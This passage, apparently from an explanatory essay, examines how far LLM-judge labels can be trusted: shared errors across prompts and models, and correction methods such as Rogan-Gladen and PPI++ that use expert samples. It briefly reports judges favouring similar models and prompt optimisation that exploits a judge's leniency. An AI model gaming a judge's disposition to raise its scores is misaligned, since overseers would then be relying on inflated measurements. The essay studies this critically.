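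Shared difficulty has a similar effect, even among people. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. The quality of chatbot answers is also a matter of degree, so an answer with a small flaw may be hard to label under both prompts. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is continuous, Dawid and Skene's estimates settle on the nearest model with separate classes instead of the true model, however many items there are.

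Several recent papers on model judges treat independence as doubtful. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes its version of the assumption as untestable and likely to fail for judges that share a base model or a prompt template. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume independence, so it gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

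This problem can arise in Murin's study of hospital summaries, which used a latent label model to combine the votes of three prompts with evidence from outside the language model (diagnosis codes and text patterns). The prompts supplied 96 of the voting sources and the outside evidence supplied 23, which could only vote yes or abstain. The label model inferred each source's accuracy from how the sources agreed, so a mistake shared by all three prompts could make them all look more accurate. Automatic rewriting of the questionnaire prompt cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75, but that drop doesn't show whether the prompt became more accurate.

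Repeating a single prompt doesn't help either. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 78.6% of wrong responses in one test. A majority vote over many runs of the same prompt would still accept most of those wrong responses.

Latent class models can still be useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the models' estimates, but that using them is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. It recommends models that allow for dependence between similar tests. This gives the company a reason not to declare either prompt's labels correct, but it still needs evidence from a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes.

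### Different models also share errors

Adding a second model provides less independent evidence than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

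With pass/fail labels, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the important question is how often they are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

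n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Rewording the prompt for all nine models left the number of effective independent votes at 2.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote, which was right on 72.0%.

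Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people. But a different test with fixed correct answers gave about the same result, 2.0 effective votes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and decision models, another kind of judge, made some of the same errors. The judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

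Better models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct. It marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and score remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

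If the company's chatbot and its judge run on similar models, the chatbot's mistakes are the ones the judge is most likely to miss. The judge will probably miss them under both prompts.

None of these studies measured how often two prompts given to the same model lead to the same errors. Two models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, so I expect two prompts given to one model to share more errors than two models do.

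### Disagreement as a marker of hard items

Disagreement between prompts may still show which items are hard. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on 14 text-labelling tasks from political science, with 100 texts each. They built 64 prompts for each task by including or leaving out each of six components, such as a role for the model, the classification rules and a cue to reason step by step. Seven open-weight models labelled the texts with every prompt. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science or public policy, labelled the same texts independently.

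The table gives the chance, in percent, that two randomly drawn prompts produce different labels for the same text. It covers the seven tasks on which the three people agreed most.

| Model | Texts on which all three people agree | Texts that divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 16.1 |
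| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 16.5 |

For every model except Mistral, the prompts disagreed about two to four times as often on texts that divided people as on other texts. The other seven tasks showed a similar pattern. Repeating the same prompt was less reliable, since it clearly identified the divisive texts for only three of the seven models.

A team without experts can use this to decide what to read first. If many flips concern answers that omit a time limit, the prompt probably needs a rule about time limits. In one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with them, though two small models agreed less.

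However, a flip is only a rough sign of difficulty. These seven tasks had 565 texts that everyone found clear and only 135 divisive ones, so about half of GPT-OSS's disagreement between prompts was on clear texts.

The 64 prompts also didn't vary strictness. When Weng and colleagues switched from a strict to a lenient policy, most of the changed labels were on records where the human labels agreed. If a label flips between the company's two prompts, the answer may just fall between their thresholds.

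Agreement is an even weaker sign that a label is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero for a unanimous panel whether the panel is right or wrong. In Kohli's experiment, the majority label was right on 63.1% of the disputed items and 90.9% of the unanimous ones, so disagreement helped identify wrong labels. But a reviewer who read only the disputed items would have missed 29 of the 280 wrong majority labels. If the company's specialist read only the 220 flips, the 40 shared errors would remain, and nobody would know how many there were.

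### When experts disagree

All of this assumes a correct label, but experts often disagree about what it is. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single correct label, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence over a model's. On the tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between two people and 0.47 to 0.64 between a model and a person, excluding Mistral. Both were much lower on the other tasks.

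Those results show that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but not that the models are as accurate as people. Agreement doesn't establish correctness, whether it is between two prompts or between a model and a person. Models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same misreadings. The human standard was also fairly low, because the three coders had no training or discussion beforehand. The researchers say a trained team would probably agree better. Clearer instructions more than doubled the agreement, so much of the earlier disagreement must have come from the instructions rather than from texts that have no right answer.

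The limit on accuracy also applies to experts. Two specialists who agree on 90% of the chatbot's answers can't both be more than 95% accurate by any single standard. If they use different standards, the company has to choose one.

Researchers often settle disagreements between labelers by discussion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had two people judge chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that clinicians helped to write. The two judges had a kappa of 0.80 over 448 judgments. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on and chose one label for each, and this consensus became the gold standard. The best model judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the consensus.

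The 0.75 and the 0.80 are close, but one measures agreement between a model and a consensus, and the other between two individuals. A combined label is usually easier to agree with than one person's. In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, the models' alpha was on average 0.08 higher with the majority of the three people than with each person separately. A consensus also hides which labels were in doubt, so the original labels are worth publishing too.

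Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some items have no single answer even under clear rules. The lower end counts every ambiguous item as a fail, and the upper end counts them all as passes. If the company treated all 220 flips as ambiguous, the share of acceptable answers would lie between 49% and 71%. That range includes the specialist's 60%, but it relies on the 780 agreed labels being correct, which the company can only check by having someone read a sample of them.

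## Estimates built on silver labels, and how a small expert sample corrects them

The company still has to put a number in its report. Suppose it releases a chatbot only if at least 65% of its answers are acceptable. It would release this one based on the relaxed prompt's estimate of 70%, but not based on the strict prompt's 50%. The specialist's reading gave 60%, so the strict prompt leads to the right decision here, although both estimates are off by 10 percentage points.

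People may also use the labels to compare two chatbots, build a training set or search automatically for a better prompt. A shifted threshold affects each of these uses differently.

### Comparing two chatbots

Let J be sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 0.625 for the relaxed prompt and 0.75 for the strict one. If we collect the terms that contain the true rate, the earlier formula for the pass rate becomes

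pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

Suppose 70% of a new chatbot's answers are good, compared with 60% of the old one's. If a prompt has the same error rates on both chatbots, subtracting one measured pass rate from the other cancels the first term and leaves J times the true difference. The new chatbot's measured lead is 6.25 points under the relaxed prompt and 7.5 under the strict one. Both figures put the chatbots in the right order but understate the true lead of 10 points.

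Now suppose the new chatbot writes tersely. The specialist accepts short answers, but the strict prompt passes only 60% of the good ones because they leave out details. The prompt's other error rates stay the same.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot, same error rates | New chatbot, terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Relaxed pass rate | 70% | 76.25% | 76.25% |
| Strict pass rate | 50% | 57.5% | 43.5% |

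The terse chatbot scores higher than the other under the relaxed prompt and lower under the strict one. A ranking therefore stays the same when the threshold changes if the judge treats both systems alike, but can reverse if it doesn't. It can also reverse by accident if the company uses different prompts for the two chatbots. The better chatbot, with 57.5% under the strict prompt, would look worse than the old one, with 70% under the relaxed prompt.

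### Research conclusions

Comparing two groups of texts carries the same risk. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results from each set of model labels with those from human labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

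The error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. Random labels gave 53%. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, compared with 8% for random labels. Errors spread evenly across both groups would rarely create a difference, so GPT-4o's errors probably depended on the group, as the strict prompt's errors depend on the chatbot's style.

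These percentages depend on a cut-off at p = 0.05. A result with p = 0.04 from one set of labels and p = 0.06 from the other counts as an error, and conclusions near the cut-off were the least reliable. But a researcher who could choose freely among the models and prompts could find a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no true difference, and for 70% of them using only the seven best models.

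The researchers also estimated that prompt style (with or without examples, detailed or brief) accounted for under 1% of the explained variation in errors. This doesn't show that wording is harmless, because the analysis held labelling accuracy constant and so excluded any effect a prompt has through accuracy. The prompts also weren't paired as strict and lenient versions.

High agreement with people doesn't make a judge model's raw scores safe to use in significance tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that these tests gave too many false positives. For marks on a scale, the risk was highest where agreement with people was "almost perfect" by many common measures. For pass/fail labels, the risk remained even when agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was high. A kappa calculated over all items can't show whether the remaining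 errors favour one of the systems being compared.

### Training data and feedback

If the company trains a new model on the answers that pass, the relaxed prompt gives it 700 examples, of which 130 (19%) are bad. The strict prompt gives it 500, of which 20 (4%) are bad. But if the company also uses the failed answers as examples of what to avoid, those examples are more accurate under the relaxed prompt. Of the 300 answers that fail under it, 30 (10%) are good, compared with 120 of 500 (24%) under the strict prompt.

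The strict prompt probably doesn't reject good answers at random. If most of the good answers it rejects are short, the new model will be trained on few good short answers and will probably learn to write longer ones.

A judge's feedback can also guide the rewriting of prompts. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this on open questions from Swiss law exams. Four models answered the questions, and a judge scored the answers. The answering model then criticised the answers that had scored worse than before and edited its own instructions. After six rounds, the researchers tested the resulting prompts on 2,541 new questions.

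They did this once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Scores rose by 4.2 to 6.7 points (out of 100) with the lenient judge's feedback and by 2.8 to 6.0 with the strict judge's. But the judge that gave the feedback also measured the gain, so these figures come from two different scales. It is fairer to compare both prompts under the same judge:

| Answering model | Strict judge's score, lenient feedback | Strict judge's score, strict feedback | Lenient judge's score, lenient feedback | Lenient judge's score, strict feedback |
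|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.4 | 49.7 | 57.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.3 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8 | 67.6 | 70.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.7 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

The prompts from lenient feedback did better in seven of the eight comparisons, including three of the four that the strict judge scored. Elganayni and colleagues say this is because lenient feedback led to general plans for structuring a legal answer, while strict feedback led to narrow prohibitions that fitted particular exam questions, such as a warning not to stray from one article of the criminal code to two others.

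This is only suggestive evidence about strictness. The two judges were different models with the same judging prompt, so their feedback may have differed in ways other than strictness. Each combination had a single optimisation run, so luck may explain some of the gaps. The gains are also measured in judge scores. The researchers read the answers to only ten questions, the ones with the largest gains, and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All of the improved answers were longer.

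### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With the judge's error rates, the company can work backwards from the pass rate to the true rate. Subtracting 1 − specificity from both sides of the formula for the pass rate and dividing by J gives

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. For the chatbot, it gives

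relaxed: (0.70 + 0.675 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.675 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.60

strict: (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

After the correction, both prompts give the specialist's figure. But the correction changes only the total, so a training set of the 700 answers that passed would still contain 130 bad ones.

The formula can't be used if a judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, because it would divide by zero. It can also give impossible results. With the relaxed prompt, the judge passes 32.5% of bad answers, so an overall pass rate of 30% would imply that −4% of the answers are good. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a result means the error rates don't fit the data, perhaps because they came from a different population.

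Their example shows how much the size of the expert sample matters. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which the researchers estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

### What 200 expert labels buy

Suppose the specialist hasn't read the 1,000 answers, but has read a separate random sample of 200 from the same chatbot and found 120 good and 80 bad. The relaxed prompt passes 114 of the good answers and 26 of the bad ones, and the strict prompt passes 96 and 4, so the error rates are the same as before. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

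[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the pass rate on the n = 1,000 answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ = 120 and m₀ = 80 are the numbers of good and bad answers in the expert sample. For the relaxed prompt, this is

(0.00021 + 0.00044 + 0.00014) / 0.391 ≈ 0.0020

The standard error is the square root, about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 51% to 69%. For the strict prompt, it runs from 52% to 68%.

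*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this simple kind of interval is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version, which adds a few imaginary correct and incorrect verdicts before calculating the interval. Here the adjustment moves each end of the interval by half a point or less, but it matters more in small samples.

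The expert labels alone would give an estimate of 120/200 = 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%. That is narrower than either corrected interval, so adding the 1,000 model labels made the estimate less precise. The next table shows how the margin of error grows as the judge gets worse, assuming that sensitivity and specificity are equal and 60% of answers are good. The last column is for PPI++, a method explained below.

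| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±4.8 points | ±3.9 points |
| 90% | ±6.5 | ±4.7 |
| 80% | ±10.6 | ±5.7 |
| 70% | ±17.7 | ±6.3 |
| 60% | ±37.3 | ±6.7 |
| No judge, 200 expert labels only | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats an estimate from the expert labels alone. Even with unlimited model labels, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 85% for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI responses is better, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

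### When the error rates differ between systems

Correcting one chatbot's pass rate with another's error rates can make a comparison worse. The terse chatbot has a strict pass rate of 43.5%. If the company corrects it with the old chatbot's error rates, it gets (0.435 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 51%, but the true rate is 70%. The terse chatbot trails the old one by 6.5 points in the raw labels and by 8.7 after the correction, because the correction divides the mistaken difference by J, which is 0.75 here. With the terse chatbot's own sensitivity of 60%, the formula gives the correct 70%.

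Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
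|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate expert labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gives a wrong answer with a narrow interval. Using separate error rates avoids that false precision, but the interval is then too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the direction of the difference right but overestimates its size.

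Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference in J and its interval. But even if that interval includes zero, a shared correction can still misjudge the gap between the systems. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

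The company should therefore get expert labels for each chatbot it compares. It doesn't need new labels when it rewrites the prompt, since it can run the new prompt on the answers the specialist has already labeled. It should keep some of those answers out of the search for a better prompt, because error rates measured on the answers used to choose a prompt will be too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

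Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's overall bias instead of its error rates. With the relaxed prompt, the judge passes 140 of the 200 answers in the expert sample and the specialist passes 120, so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from the pass rate of 70% gives 60%. With the strict prompt, the judge passes 100 of the 200, so its pass rate is 10 points too low, and adding 10 points to 50% also gives 60%.

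A refinement, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (pass rate on the 1,000 − pass rate on the 200)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels match the expert's, and is about 0.6 for both of the company's prompts. For a useless judge the best λ is close to 0, so the PPI++ margins in the earlier table approach the expert-only margin, while the Rogan-Gladen margins become very large.

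| Method | Relaxed prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels only | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.8 | ±7.5 |
| PPI | ±6.1 | ±5.9 |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 | ±5.0 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++ for pass/fail labels. In the paper's test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes as the expert sample, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

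That is a big improvement on Rogan-Gladen, but those expert samples contained only 41 to 49 votes. The usual formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points for samples of that size without any judge, so the judges were too weak to help. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge's labels should have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with human labels for the judge to be worth using. The squared correlation is 0.45 for the company's relaxed prompt and 0.54 for the strict one.

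Unlike Rogan-Gladen, PPI needs an expert sample with the same share of good answers as the data. If the specialist had labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers, the relaxed prompt would pass 63.75% of them, 13.75 points too many. PPI would then estimate 56%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 60%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of good answers. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, since teams often collect expert labels once and reuse them on later data. PPI avoids the problem if experts label a fresh random sample from each system.

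Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic about corrections in general. They tested two methods that, like PPI, combine model labels with a small human sample. With 100 human labels, one method kept false positives at about 5%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected methods. But the corrections increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, a lower average error rate than any method that used a model. Correcting model labels with a small expert sample can remove bias, but the sample is still too small to reveal small differences.

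### Without any expert labels

If the company can't get any expert labels, it can at least show how much its figure depends on the prompt:

1. Write down what counts as acceptable before running anything, including whether a missing detail matters.
2. Write a strict and a relaxed prompt for that one standard, so that they differ only in how they treat doubtful cases. The company's current prompts don't qualify, because they also differ in what an answer must contain.
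3. Fix the model and settings, then run each prompt on every answer at least twice.
4. Report the pass rate of every run and every prompt tried, along with the lowest and highest.

The last step follows Baumann and colleagues, who recommend registering all models and prompts in advance and publishing the results from all of them, so that nobody can choose a preferred result afterwards. Reiter and colleagues cite a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that similarly recommends testing labelling systems under plausible alternative wordings, decision rules and models.

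The company would report a range of 50% to 70% for the 1,000 answers. For all of the chatbot's answers, sampling error would widen the range to about 47% to 73%.

The range contains the true share of good answers only if the strict prompt fails at least as many good answers as it passes bad ones, and the relaxed prompt passes at least as many bad answers as it fails good ones. Suppose the help pages contain an outdated refund rule, and 150 of the answers we counted as good repeat it. Both prompts pass all 150. The true share is then 45%, but the reported range is still 50% to 70%.

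Averaging the prompts' estimates gives 60%, which was right in the original example only because the two errors were equal and opposite. With the outdated rule, the strict prompt's estimate is 5 points too high and the relaxed prompt's is 25 points too high, so the average is 15 points too high. Each prompt's error has a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own, and averaging more prompts can shrink only the second part.

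The company can also put assumed error rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula, as Edwards and colleagues suggest when there are no validation data. If it believes that the strict prompt passes 75% to 90% of good answers and 2% to 10% of bad ones, a pass rate of 50% implies a true rate between 50% and 66%. The true rate could fall outside that range if those assumptions are wrong. If a specialist read 50 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be about ±14 points, roughly as wide as the 47% to 73% range. An interval built that way contains the true rate about 95% of the time.
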